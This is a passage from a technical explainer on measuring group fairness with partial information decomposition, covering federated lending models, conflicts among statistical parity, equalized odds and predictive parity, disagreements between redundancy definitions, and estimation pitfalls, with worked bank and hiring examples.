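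ε_g and ε_l are the limits on acceptable overall and local disparity. With two banks, two genders and two labels, there are only eight numbers to choose, one approval rate for each combination. The banks have to share counts for those combinations, but not individual records.

The problem is convex, like the minimization that defines unique information. If one decision rule is applied to a random half of the customers and another to the rest, the error rate of this mixture is the average of the two rules' error rates. Its overall and local disparities are at most the averages of theirs, because the mixed decisions cannot reveal more about gender than the two rules do on average. A mixture of two permitted rules is therefore also permitted. Solving the problem for many pairs of limits gives the best attainable accuracy for each pair.

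The college table gives an example small enough to solve by hand. If its departments are banks and its acceptance rates are repayment rates, then 20% of customers repay at one bank and 80% at the other, regardless of gender.

| Disparity that must be zero | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Local | 100% |
| Overall | 76% |
| Both | 70% |

A perfect predictor is already locally fair, so requiring local fairness adds no errors. Overall, 74% of men and 26% of women would repay. If the model approves both groups at the same rate, anywhere between those figures, it must misjudge at least 24% of people on average. Requiring both kinds of fairness means the approval rate must also be the same at both banks. Since 20% of applicants would repay at one bank and 80% at the other, the minimum error rate rises to 30%.

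The 100% in the table assumes a model could predict repayment perfectly. The optimization allows this because it contains no features, so 100% is an upper limit that real models may not approach. For a more realistic limit on the Adult census data, Hamman and Dutta first trained an ordinary classifier. They then allowed only rules that keep its decisions, reverse them, approve everyone or reject everyone, with probabilities that may differ between men and women.

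They also solved the problem for simulated customers with two features. The features were bell-shaped around (2, 2) for people with a positive label and around (−2, −2) for the others, and customers belonged to the group Z = 1 if the first feature was positive. The researchers divided these customers between two banks in three ways:

- **Evenly.** Group membership was independent of the bank. The disparity was unique, and tightening either limit lowered accuracy.
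- **By group.** The bank matched Z for 90% of customers. Redundancy dominated, and accuracy depended almost entirely on the overall limit. With both disparities at zero, no model could exceed 64%.
- **By group and label together.** Customers went to the banks so that Y = Z⊕S. Synergy dominated, and accuracy depended mainly on the local limit.

In the third division, the people who deserve approval are men at one bank and women at the other, so a perfect predictor favors them. A lower-accuracy result there partly reflects how the researchers sorted the customers. A less extreme version of this division on the Adult dataset produced mostly synergy, with some redundancy.

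### Federated training on Adult

For the training experiments, Hamman and Dutta divided the Adult records between two simulated banks and trained a shared network with two layers of 32 units. Each bank trained for two passes through its data before the server averaged the weights. The researchers estimated the components with dit, then trained again with a penalty at each bank on its own violation of statistical parity. The results are in bits:

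| Division of customers | Local | Overall | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Local, with penalty | Overall, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0 | 0 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |
| By gender | 0.0014 | 0.0431 | 0 | 0.0431 | 0.0014 | 0.0110 | 0.0626 |
| By gender and income together | 0.1761 | 0.0317 | 0 | 0.0317 | 0.1761 | 0.0935 | 0.0418 |

In the division by gender, one bank's customers were 90% women and the other's were 90% men. In the division by gender and income, one bank had mostly high-earning men and low-earning women, and the other had everyone else. No real bank chooses its customers like this, so the large synergy illustrates how the measure works but is little evidence about real lending.

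The local penalty worked well only with the even division. Hamman and Dutta say it made disparities worse in the other two divisions, but in the division by gender and income it nearly halved local disparity and raised only overall disparity. In the division by gender, the penalty also raised local disparity, which it was meant to reduce. This suggests a problem with the penalty or the averaging of weights, which the theorems do not cover.

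The local disparity in the division by gender is low, at 0.0014 bits, but at a bank with one woman for every nine men it is compatible with an approval gap of up to 12 percentage points.

In another set of runs, the researchers kept the two banks the same size and varied the share of women at one of them. About a third of the people in the Adult dataset are women, so a share of 33% divides the women evenly between the banks, and a share of 66% puts nearly all of them at that one bank.

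| Women at one bank | Local | Overall | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0262 | 0.0342 | 0 | 0.0342 | 0.0262 | 86.5% |
| 33% | 0.0340 | 0.0340 | 0.0340 | 0 | 0 | 87.3% |
| 50% | 0.0368 | 0.0413 | 0.0023 | 0.0390 | 0.0345 | 86.8% |
| 66% | 0.0185 | 0.0325 | 0 | 0.0325 | 0.0185 | 86.4% |

Overall disparity and accuracy barely change, but the unique information drops from all of the disparity to none of it. The model that approved 80% of men and 20% of women everywhere had the same pattern. Most likely, the networks treat men and women much as before, and only the way the decomposition classifies the disparity has changed. Runs with ten banks show the same shift. With an even division, all 0.0376 bits of disparity were unique, and with a moderately uneven one, 0.0107 bits were unique and 0.0289 were redundant.

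Small differences between the rows may be noise. The paper gives no margins of error, and the accuracy for the even division is 84.5% in one set of runs and 87.3% in the other.

Local disparity is also an average across banks, so it can hide a high disparity at one of them. In one run with a partly shuffled version of the division by gender and income, the average was 0.093 bits, but one bank had 0.184 bits and the other 0.002. Hamman and Dutta mention that a variant of their optimization could limit the disparity at the worst bank instead.

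### Later methods for both kinds of fairness

Researchers in 2025 accepted that local and overall fairness can conflict and focused on how to achieve them. Rychener and colleagues, who cited Hamman and Dutta's results as agreeing with their own, explained why penalizing disparity at each bank separately is not enough. They proved that no penalty on overall disparity equals a weighted average of the same penalty at each bank, if the penalty is zero only when both groups' predictions have the same distribution. To solve this, they circulated a sample of predictions from all the banks in each round of training, so that each bank could compare its own predictions with the pooled ones.

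In *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate how much accuracy a model loses when it must meet both constraints. They call the question unexplored, although Hamman and Dutta had already posed it as an optimization problem for yes-or-no decisions. Duan and Xu's method also handles equalized odds and decisions with more than two outcomes. It adjusts a trained model by solving a linear program, which computers can do quickly, but it considers only some of the possible models.

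One of their tests predicts who has public health insurance, with each of the 50 US states as a participant. The gaps are differences in true positive rate between white and non-white people, in percentage points:

| Constraint | Average gap within states | Overall gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 6.2 | 77.8% |
| Overall | 16.3 | 0.1 | 76.6% |
| Local | 4.8 | 2.0 | 76.5% |
| Both | 4.1 | 0.1 | 76.4% |

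Removing the overall gap increased the average gap within states by more than half. This is better evidence of a real conflict than the Adult experiments, because the states are actual populations that weren't constructed to produce the conflict. Meeting both constraints lowered accuracy barely more than meeting either one alone. For skin images divided among five age-based communities, however, overall fairness between the sexes lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, and both constraints together lowered it by 6.

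*FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) derives the form of the most accurate classifiers under both constraints, again for more than two outcomes, and lets each participant have its own classifier. Its method can apply the constraints during training or adjust a trained model. *LoGoFair* (2025) also adjusts trained models to meet both constraints.

These methods use gaps in rates or differences between distributions and do not need unique, redundant or synergistic information. An auditor may not need these components either, because computing them requires counts of the men and women each bank approves and rejects, and those counts already give the size and direction of the approval gap at each bank and overall.

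## Statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity compared

The COMPAS risk scores started the best-known argument over fairness criteria. ProPublica checked a version of equalized odds and found that the program had labeled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, checked a version of predictive parity and replied that among defendants with the same score, the same fraction reoffended in both groups. Both claims were correct. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) describes the argument as a revival of a debate about educational and employment tests that began in the 1960s.

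In *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs*, Hamman and Dutta use the decomposition to work out where such criteria overlap or conflict. The target is again the sensitive attribute Z, and the two sources are the prediction Ŷ and the true label Y.

### The gaps as sums

With these sources, the gap from each criterion is the sum of two components:

- Statistical parity: I(Z;Ŷ) = Uni(Z:Ŷ|Y) + Red(Z:Ŷ,Y)
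- Equalized odds: I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = Uni(Z:Ŷ|Y) + Syn(Z:Ŷ,Y)
- Predictive parity: I(Z;Y|Ŷ) = Uni(Z:Y|Ŷ) + Syn(Z:Ŷ,Y)

A fourth sum involves the base rates, the shares of each group with a positive label:

I(Z;Y) = Uni(Z:Y|Ŷ) + Red(Z:Ŷ,Y)

This quantity is zero when the base rates are equal. It depends only on the data, so changing the model can move information between the quantity's two parts without changing their total.

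Hamman and Dutta give one invented hiring process for each component, with equal numbers of men and women:

| Component | Gaps that include it | Hiring process | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique to the prediction | Statistical parity, equalized odds | Hires every man and no woman, though both are equally qualified | 1 |
| Redundant | Statistical parity | Hires exactly the qualified people, and qualification matches gender for 90% | 0.53 |
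| Synergistic | Equalized odds, predictive parity | Hires qualified men and unqualified women, and both groups are equally qualified | 1 |
| Unique to the label | Predictive parity | Hires by lottery, and qualification matches gender for 90% | 0.53 |

The statistical parity and predictive parity gaps have no component in common, so no component belongs to all three gaps. The company that hires only men meets predictive parity perfectly because everyone it hires is a man and everyone it rejects is a woman, which leaves no men and women with the same prediction to compare.

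### Deriving the conflicts

No component can be negative, so a gap of zero means both of its components are zero.

Statistical parity requires the redundant information and the information unique to the prediction to be zero, and predictive parity requires the same of the synergy and the information unique to the label. If a model meets both criteria, all four terms are zero, so I(Z;Y) must also be zero. Therefore, no model can meet both criteria if base rates differ.

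When equalized odds and predictive parity both hold, only the redundant information remains. I(Z;Ŷ) and I(Z;Y) both equal it, so the prediction contains exactly as much information about gender as the label does.

When statistical parity and equalized odds both hold, the only term that can be nonzero is the information about the protected attribute Z that is unique to the label Y. The predictive parity gap then equals I(Z;Y), and the sums are consistent.

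The sums also say something about models that meet one criterion or none. Adding the statistical parity and predictive parity gaps gives all four components once each. So does adding I(Z;Y) and the equalized odds gap. Therefore

I(Z;Ŷ) + I(Z;Y|Ŷ) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;Ŷ|Y)

The statistical parity and predictive parity gaps add up to I(Z;Y) plus the equalized odds gap, so their sum is never less than I(Z;Y). Among models that meet equalized odds, lowering the statistical parity gap raises the predictive parity gap by the same amount, and vice versa. If a model meets either statistical parity or predictive parity, its gap for the other exceeds its equalized odds gap by I(Z;Y).

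### Five lending rules for the same applicants

North Bank's applicants can illustrate all of this. Of its 200 male applicants, 150 would repay, and of its 200 female applicants, 50 would. I(Z;Y) is 0.189 bits. Suppose the bank considers five rules:

- Perfect prediction: approve everyone who would repay and nobody else.
- Current rule: approve 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups (90% accurate).
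- Lenient rule: approve everyone who would repay, plus 30 men and 10 women who would not (also 90% accurate).
- Equal shares: approve 100 men, all of whom would repay, and 100 women, 50 of whom would (75% accurate).
- Lottery: approve a random half of each group, whether or not they would repay (50% accurate).

| Rule | Statistical parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap | Unique to prediction | Redundant | Synergistic | Unique to label |
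|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 0.189 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |
| Current rule | 0.119 | 0 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Lenient rule | 0.296 | 0.107 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 0 | 0.123 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.189 |
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 |

Every row contains a gap of zero, which determines all four components whatever definition of unique information one prefers.

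The current and lenient rules illustrate the COMPAS argument on a small scale. Both make the same number of mistakes. Under the lenient rule, five in six approved applicants would repay among both men and women, but the bank approves 60% of male defaulters and 7% of female defaulters. The current rule approves male and female defaulters at the same rate, but the men it approves are more likely to repay than the women.

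Two gaps that share a component do not necessarily fall together. If the bank moved from the lenient rule to equal shares, it would remove the 0.107 bits that count toward both statistical parity and equalized odds. But the equalized odds gap would rise slightly, to 0.123 bits, because the new rule refuses 50 men who would repay and approves 50 women who would not.

### What the sums do not prove

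Only perfect prediction and the lottery meet two criteria at once. That is no accident, but the sums alone cannot explain it.

Take statistical parity and equalized odds. Write p for a group's base rate, t for the share of repayers a lender approves and f for the share of defaulters it approves. The group's approval rate is pt + (1−p)f. Equalized odds makes t and f the same in both groups, so the approval rates can be equal only if

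(p₁ − p₀)(t − f) = 0

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, conclude that when base rates differ, a decision can meet both criteria only if its true positive rate t equals its false positive rate f, which makes it no better than a lottery. In their invented example, a bank decides which mortgage applications to examine further. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. The bank can meet both criteria by selecting 30% of repayers and 30% of the rest in each group. If it instead selects 70% of repayers and 30% of the rest in each group, it still meets equalized odds but violates statistical parity, because it selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones.

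This proof depends on the label having only two values. Suppose a label records full repayment, late repayment or default. Half the men repay in full and half default. Among the women, a quarter repay in full, half repay late and a quarter default. A lender approves everyone who repays in full, a random half of late payers and no defaulters, so it approves 50% of both groups. Its decisions meet statistical parity and equalized odds and are informative about the label, but the label depends on gender. The decomposition applies to labels with any number of values, so its sums alone cannot prove a result that fails for labels with three values.

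Equalized odds and predictive parity need a similar extra step, because the sums show only that the prediction and the label carry equal amounts of information about gender, not that they match for any applicant. With base rate p, true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the share of approved applicants who repay is pt / (pt + (1−p)f). If groups have different base rates but the same t and f, this share can be equal across groups only if t or f is zero. The share of refused applicants who would repay can be equal only if t or f is one. Only a perfect predictor, or one that is always wrong, satisfies both conditions.

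Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a version of this result for risk scores. They require scores to be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome, and they require people with the same outcome to have the same average score in both groups. Both conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. In the approximate case, the information sums give the weaker conclusion that the statistical parity gap must be close to I(Z;Y) if the equalized odds and predictive parity gaps are small.

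Of the three conflicts, only the one between statistical parity and predictive parity can be fully proved from the sums. Matsui Smola and Smola derive all three conflicts from the law of total expectation, which connects a group's overall average with its averages for each outcome. They also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, since a difference between the groups' data can always violate some criterion outside the list. A model could therefore have all four components equal to zero and still violate another fairness criterion.

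### Penalties on the Adult data

Hamman and Dutta tested the sums on the Adult census data, again with gender as Z. They trained a network with penalties for one, two or all three criteria and estimated the components with dit. The network was the same size as the one Dutta and colleagues had used on these records. The gaps in the table are the sums of the components Hamman and Dutta published, in bits.

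| Penalties | Redundant | Unique to prediction | Synergistic | Unique to label | Statistical parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0.012 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Predictive parity | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Equalized odds | 0.011 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
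| Statistical parity and equalized odds | 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Statistical parity and predictive parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 |

I(Z;Y) is 0.037 bits in this dataset, and the redundant information and the information unique to the label add up to that figure in every row, apart from rounding. This equality holds for any table of genders, labels and predictions, but the experiment can show where each penalty moves the information.

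Hamman and Dutta say the first network achieved statistical parity, but a gap of 0.012 bits remains. Because women make up about a third of the dataset, this could correspond to a difference of up to about 14 percentage points between women and men in yes-or-no predictions. The equalized odds penalty reduced the statistical parity gap just as much.

The penalties in the last three rows all include predictive parity, yet these networks have the largest predictive parity gaps in the table. Adding a predictive parity penalty to the statistical parity penalty raised that gap from 0.025 to 0.037 bits. A network that gave everyone the same prediction would produce exactly these figures, as would one that predicted at random. If the zeros were exact, the argument about t and f would mean that the predictions contained no information about income. The figures are rounded to three decimals, so the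 networks may have some predictive power, but the paper gives neither accuracy nor results for a network without penalties, so it is hard to tell whether they were useful.

### The chain-rule account of gradual compatibility

Two years before the decomposition paper, an AAAI conference paper had already asked whether a model can improve on several criteria without fully meeting them. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, the extended version of that paper, use the same three gaps. They split two of them with the chain rule, the ordinary rule for adding up mutual information:

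I(Z;Y|Ŷ) = −I(Y;Ŷ) + I(Y;Ŷ|Z) + I(Z;Y)

I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = −I(Y;Ŷ) + I(Y;Ŷ|Z) + I(Z;Ŷ)

Hertweck and Räz call I(Y;Ŷ) accuracy, I(Y;Ŷ|Z) balance and I(Z;Y) legacy, since the last describes the world independently of the model. The statistical parity gap, I(Z;Ŷ), appears in the equation for equalized odds but not in the one for predictive parity. They therefore expected a penalty on either statistical parity or equalized odds to help with the other. They also hoped that equalized odds and predictive parity would improve together, because both equations contain accuracy and balance.

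Hertweck and Räz trained logistic regressions on Adult, German Credit and ProPublica's COMPAS records, with penalty weights from 0 to 100. They report that, as expected, penalizing the statistical parity gap also reduced the equalized odds gap, and vice versa, with a similar loss of accuracy. Equalized odds and predictive parity did not reliably improve together. The only encouraging result was on German Credit, where penalizing the predictive parity gap seemed to reduce the equalized odds gap. They suggest that ordinary training already brings a model close to predictive parity, so a penalty can do little to improve it.

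Subtracting their second equation from their first gives another explanation:

I(Z;Y|Ŷ) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;Ŷ|Y) − I(Z;Ŷ)

If a penalty lowers the statistical parity and equalized odds gaps by equal amounts, the predictive parity gap does not change. If it lowers the statistical parity gap by more than the equalized odds gap, the predictive parity gap must rise.

Adding up the components gave this same equation. All five of Hamman and Dutta's theorems follow from it and the fact that mutual information is never negative, so the conflicts between criteria can be derived without partial information decomposition.

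The decomposition goes beyond the two chain-rule equations by splitting the terms they share. Balance minus accuracy equals synergy minus redundancy, which is interaction information with the sign reversed. The decomposition separates synergy from redundancy, and so quantifies how much of the statistical parity gap also counts toward equalized odds.

That figure does not reliably predict whether the two gaps will fall together. If North Bank switched to a proxy for gender and approved 70% of men and 30% of women, whether or not they would repay, its statistical parity gap would be 0.119 bits and its equalized odds gap 0.090 bits. Under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, the decisions would contain no unique information about gender, as with the company that hired by hobby. The first gap would be entirely redundant and the second entirely synergistic, so they would not overlap. Yet if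 the bank relied less on the proxy and approved 60% of men and 40% of women, both gaps would fall by about three quarters, to 0.029 and 0.022 bits. A direct test of whether the gaps fall together is to retrain a model with a penalty and measure both, as Hertweck and Räz did.

I(Z;Y) is the most useful of these quantities for a lender to calculate first when choosing a criterion, because it sets the minimum for the statistical parity and predictive parity gaps combined. The Dutch human rights institute's framework for assessing discrimination calls for a check equivalent to statistical parity when organizations use profiling to select people for investigation. Bargh and colleagues similarly recommend comparing the groups' base rates before relying on that check.

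## How much the results depend on the definition and the estimator

A warehouse company has 400 applicants: 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women. Its critical feature is a lifting test, which all the men pass and all the women fail. The company ignores the test and hires every white applicant and no Black applicant.

Few people would accept the lifting test as an excuse for this disparity, because the test has nothing to do with race. But if an auditor records race and gender together as a single sensitive attribute Z, some definitions of redundancy exempt the entire disparity and others exempt none.

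There are four equally common groups, so Z has an entropy of 2 bits. The decision reveals race and the test reveals gender, each of which is 1 bit, so together they reveal all of Z. As in the earlier three-bit example, the identities allow any redundancy from 0 to 1 bit.

### Why the definitions disagree

Williams and Beer's definition takes the groups one at a time. For each group z, it measures how much each source tells an observer about that group, takes the smaller amount, and averages over the groups:

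Red(Z:A,B) = Σ Pr(z) min{ i(z;A), i(z;B) }

i(z;A) = Σ Pr(a|z) log₂ [ Pr(z|a) / Pr(z) ]

White women, for example, are a quarter of the applicants. Learning that the company hired an applicant means learning that the applicant is white, which doubles the probability of a white woman to a half and so provides 1 bit. Learning that an applicant failed the lifting test means learning that she is a woman, which also doubles the probability and provides 1 bit. Both amounts are 1 bit, so the minimum is 1 bit. The same is true of the other three groups, so the redundancy is 1 bit and the decision has no unique information.

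Barrett's rule for Gaussian variables sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two mutual informations. An auditor who applies it here gets the same result, because both mutual informations are 1 bit.

Bertschinger and colleagues instead minimize I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) over all joint distributions that preserve each source's relationship to Z. Here an applicant's group determines both the decision and the test result, so the actual distribution is the only candidate. In it, the decision provides 1 bit about Z once the test result is known, so the unique information is 1 bit and the test exempts nothing. This fits their betting setup, since an agent paid for guessing race does better with the decisions than with the test results.

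Malte Harder and colleagues had already objected that Williams and Beer's definition treats equal amounts of information as the same information. That objection seems decisive when the definition is used to decide what a critical feature can excuse.

The auditor could also avoid the problem by using race alone as the target. The test carries no information about race, so its redundancy with the decision is zero under any definition that rules out negative components. But separate audits of race and gender would miss a company that hires only white men and Black women, because its decisions carry no information about either attribute alone.

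With a single two-valued attribute, the definitions can still differ, but by less. Suppose a critical feature reveals the gender of a random 30% of North Bank's applicants and nothing about the others. Under both Williams and Beer's definition and Barrett's rule, there is no unique information in the bank's decisions. Under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues, 0.010 of the 0.119 bits is unique.

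### The main alternatives

The table applies five definitions to the warehouse company. The amounts are in bits.

| Definition | Redundant | Unique to decision | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | Treats equal amounts as the same information |
| Smaller mutual information | 1 | 0 | Same problem |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 1 | Full decomposition only for two sources |
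| Kolchinsky | 0 | 1 | Components need not add up to the total |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | Components can be negative |

Artemy Kolchinsky's definition uses the same idea of imitation as Blackwell's theorem. Redundancy is the most information about Z that any variable can carry if it could be imitated from either source alone by adding noise. Anything imitated from the warehouse company's decisions can depend only on race, and anything imitated from the test only on gender, so only pure noise qualifies and redundancy is zero. The definition works for any number of sources. Kolchinsky defines union information, the information available from at least one source, separately from redundancy, so the components need not add up.

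The shared-exclusions measure, by Abdullah Makkeh and others, starts from what two observers both know. Suppose the company hires a woman who failed the test. One observer learns from the decision that she is white, and the other learns from the test result that she is a woman. Both therefore know that the applicant is white or a woman, which rules out only Black men. The probability of the correct group rises from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.

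Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, defend this as a legitimate meaning of redundancy. They accept negative components only when a measure's proponents can explain them, for instance as misinformation. That is hard to use in an audit. Conor Finn and Joseph Lizier's measure, which also allows negative components, finds 1 bit of redundancy when one source is Z itself and the other is independent of Z. With this measure, a company that hired every man and no woman could exempt its whole disparity by declaring a coin flip critical.

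Some definitions also drop the assumption that redundant and unique information depend only on how each source separately relates to the target. That assumption caused the error for the company that ignored its coding test and hired by hobby, but dropping it does not guarantee a better answer. The shared-exclusions formula gives −0.165 bits of unique information for the hobby model and −0.156 bits for the model that used the test, so an auditor who ranked the companies by these figures would rate the hobby company as fairer.

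*Extracting Unique Information Through Markov Relations* (Gurushankar, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) proposes two more definitions of unique information, motivated by fairness and meant to provide a usable variable as well as an amount. One defines unique information as the most information about the true label that a variable T can carry while being independent of the sensitive attribute, where T is computed from the features with or without added noise. A developer could use T as a fair decision. Subtracting each source's unique information from its mutual information with the label can give two different values for redundancy, so these definitions do not produce an ordinary decomposition.

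They would also be a poor replacement in the hiring audits, where T would have to be derived from the decision and be independent of the critical feature. If a yes-or-no decision depends even slightly on the critical feature, only pure noise meets that condition, so unique information would be zero.

Of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues review, the one by Bertschinger and colleagues satisfies the most properties, 16 of the 20 they check. It is never negative with two sources, and it changes only slightly when the data change slightly, whereas Kolchinsky's measure can jump. Critics of the Bertschinger measure say that it overestimates redundancy by creating artificial correlation between the sources, which fairly describes what happens with the hobby model. It is still a sensible default for two sources, provided the auditor checks a finding of zero unique information before accepting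 it as an excuse.

### Requirements that cannot hold together

A better formula could not have every property that researchers want. The main conflicts are:

| Requirements that conflict | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| No negative components; a chain rule for the target; no effect from relabeling values | Two or more |
| Williams and Beer's basic rules for redundancy; a chain rule for the target | Two or more |
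| No negative components; no redundancy when the target is a copy of two independent sources; no effect from relabeling values | Three or more |

Ordinary mutual information follows a chain rule, so an auditor can analyze race first, then gender among people of the same race, and add the results. Matthias and colleagues prove that redundancy cannot follow this rule if no component may be negative and the order of race and gender must not matter.

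The counterexample in their proof is easy to turn into a hiring process. Suppose the warehouse company still hires all white applicants and no Black applicants, but its critical feature is now a test that white men and Black women pass and everyone else fails.

- **Race first.** Half of each racial group passes, so the test reveals nothing about race and shares nothing with the decision. Among people of the same race, the decision reveals nothing about gender. The total redundancy is 0 bits.
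- **Gender first.** Neither the decision nor the test reveals anything about gender alone. Among people of the same gender, both reveal race exactly. The total redundancy is 1 bit.

The order alone determines whether the test exempts none or all of the disparity. The proof needs only the requirements that a source with no information about the target shares none, and that two sources that each determine the target share all of it, rather than the full ban on negative components.

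Liardi and colleagues show that the chain rule also conflicts with the rules Williams and Beer started from: the order of the sources makes no difference, a single source's redundancy is its mutual information with the target, and adding a source never increases redundancy. Both results hold even with two sources, so an auditor who uses such a measure should calculate the components directly for race and gender as a pair.

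The conflict in the last row of the table refines a 2014 result by Johannes Rauh and colleagues. Suppose two yes-or-no features, D₁ and D₂, are independent fair coin flips, a third is D₃ = D₁⊕D₂, and Z consists of four groups, one for each combination of D₁ and D₂. Each feature carries 1 bit about Z, but all three together carry only 2 bits, so some of their information must overlap if no component is negative. Yet any two of the features are independent and together identify the group, as the decision and the lifting test did at the warehouse company. A definition that assigns zero redundancy in the warehouse case must also assign zero to any two of these features, unless its results depend on how the auditor labels the groups.

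The definition of Bertschinger and colleagues meets all three requirements when there are only two sources. The proofs concern discrete variables and definitions meant to work for every joint distribution, so a definition restricted to some kinds of data might avoid the conflicts.

### Separating several features

The fairness measures covered here have avoided the three-source problem by combining variables so that each decomposition has only two sources. Dutta and colleagues treat all the critical features as one source, and their Shapley calculation compares the decision with one set of features at a time.

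The problem returns if an auditor wants to know, for example, how much information about race is in both income and address but not in education. Two sources give four components and three equations. Three sources give 18 components and seven equations, and four sources give 166 components and 15 equations. The auditor would then have to accept negative components, choose a definition that finds redundancy in cases like the lifting test, or let the group labels affect the results.

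Liardi and colleagues used an automatic theorem prover to find the largest sets of properties that no known result rules out. If Williams and Beer's basic rules hold, a two-source measure could have 19 of the 20 properties, all except the chain rule. For more sources, the maximum is 18, and only if components can be negative. No existing measure reaches these limits, so there may be undiscovered conflicts among the properties.

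Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) doubt that better rules can help. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* uses the same three-feature example, in which the parts add up to 3 bits but the whole is 2 bits. For that special case, it proposes a different summation rule that leaves out one of the parts. Liardi and colleagues point out that a proof of this kind of conflict by Lyu and colleagues assumes non-negative components without listing that assumption.

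Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, construct two systems with identical components but different mutual information between the sources and the target. In both, the target is three bits, and an observer can recover each bit from one source alone or from the other two together. In one system the three target bits are independent, so the sources carry 3 bits about the target. In the other, the third target bit is the exclusive-or of the first two, so the sources carry only 2. Lyu and colleagues assign three 1-bit components to each system and conclude that no function of the components can recover the total mutual information.

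The proof does not depend on a particular formula for redundancy, but it assumes that each target bit counts in full toward its component. A decomposition whose components must add up to the total would have to assign different values to the two systems. Matthias and colleagues insist on this addition rule because without it the components cannot all have the meanings their names suggest, so the disagreement is partly about the purpose of a decomposition.

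Auditors can still study many sources with coarser quantities. *Auditing Algorithmic Bias in Transformer-Based Trading* (Gerami and Duraiswami, 2025) applies Kolchinsky's union information to a model that predicts Nvidia's share price from the recent returns of five stocks. It subtracts each stock's mutual information with the prediction from the union information of all five, and treats a smaller remainder as greater influence. The union information is the same for every stock, so mutual information alone would give the same ranking on any given day. This example has no protected group, but a fairness audit that ranked features this way would have the same limitation.

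### Computing the components

Once an auditor has chosen a definition and knows the joint distribution, computing the components is rarely the main source of error. Standard solvers handle the convex minimization behind unique information well. *MaxEnt3D_Pid* (Makkeh, Chicharro and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of a solver for a three-source extension of the Bertschinger definition. On small logic problems with known answers, the errors were around a billionth. In larger tests, where the target was a copy of three independent sources with up to 50 values each, the worst error was 0.00001% and the slowest run took 100 seconds. Every test started from a known distribution, so these figures exclude error from estimating the distribution from a sample.

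Before running such a solver, an auditor has to sort continuous values into bins, and the choice of bins can reverse a finding. Suppose a company hires everyone who reaches the top level of a three-level test, and the test is the critical feature:

| Test level | Men | Women | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20% | No |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | No |
| High | 60% | 20% | Yes |

With equal numbers of men and women, the disparity is 0.125 bits, all of it exempt because the test level determines the decision. If the auditor combines the middle and high levels, 80% of men and 80% of women are in the upper bin, so the binned test carries no information about gender. The redundancy then drops to zero and all 0.125 bits become unique to the decision, even though nothing about the company has changed.

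Binning the model's output can only hide information about gender, but binning the critical feature can make an exempt disparity look non-exempt. An audit should therefore repeat the calculation with several sets of bins, including one that matches any cutoff the company uses.

Gaussian formulas avoid bins by working from correlations. They are quick to compute, but they overestimate information when samples are small and dimensions are many. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) corrects for this by assuming that the union information is too high by the same fraction as the joint mutual information, whose error is known. In 100 runs of each of two simulated setups, with ten dimensions per variable, the correction brought the components closer to their true values, even in small samples. The paper does not prove that the correction removes all the bias. Barrett's simple rule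 also requires a one-dimensional target, so extending the correlation penalties to race and gender as a pair could repeat the mistake made with the lifting test.

Neural estimators don't require binning the data or assuming that it follows a normal distribution. A common type trains a network to distinguish real pairs of Z and Ŷ from randomly shuffled ones. If Z and Ŷ are independent, the network can do no better than chance. The better it distinguishes the pairs, the higher the estimated mutual information. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the network failed to detect the dependence. Unique information is harder to estimate than mutual information because the estimator must also search over joint distributions.

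Halder and colleagues used a network only to sort data into clusters before counting. This approach still has the binning problem, because the clusters can discard most of the information in a feature.

### Apparent disparity in small samples

Sampling error makes estimates of mutual information too high on average. Even if a decision is independent of gender, men and women in a small sample will rarely have exactly equal approval rates. Mutual information counts a difference in either direction as positive, so these chance differences don't cancel out.

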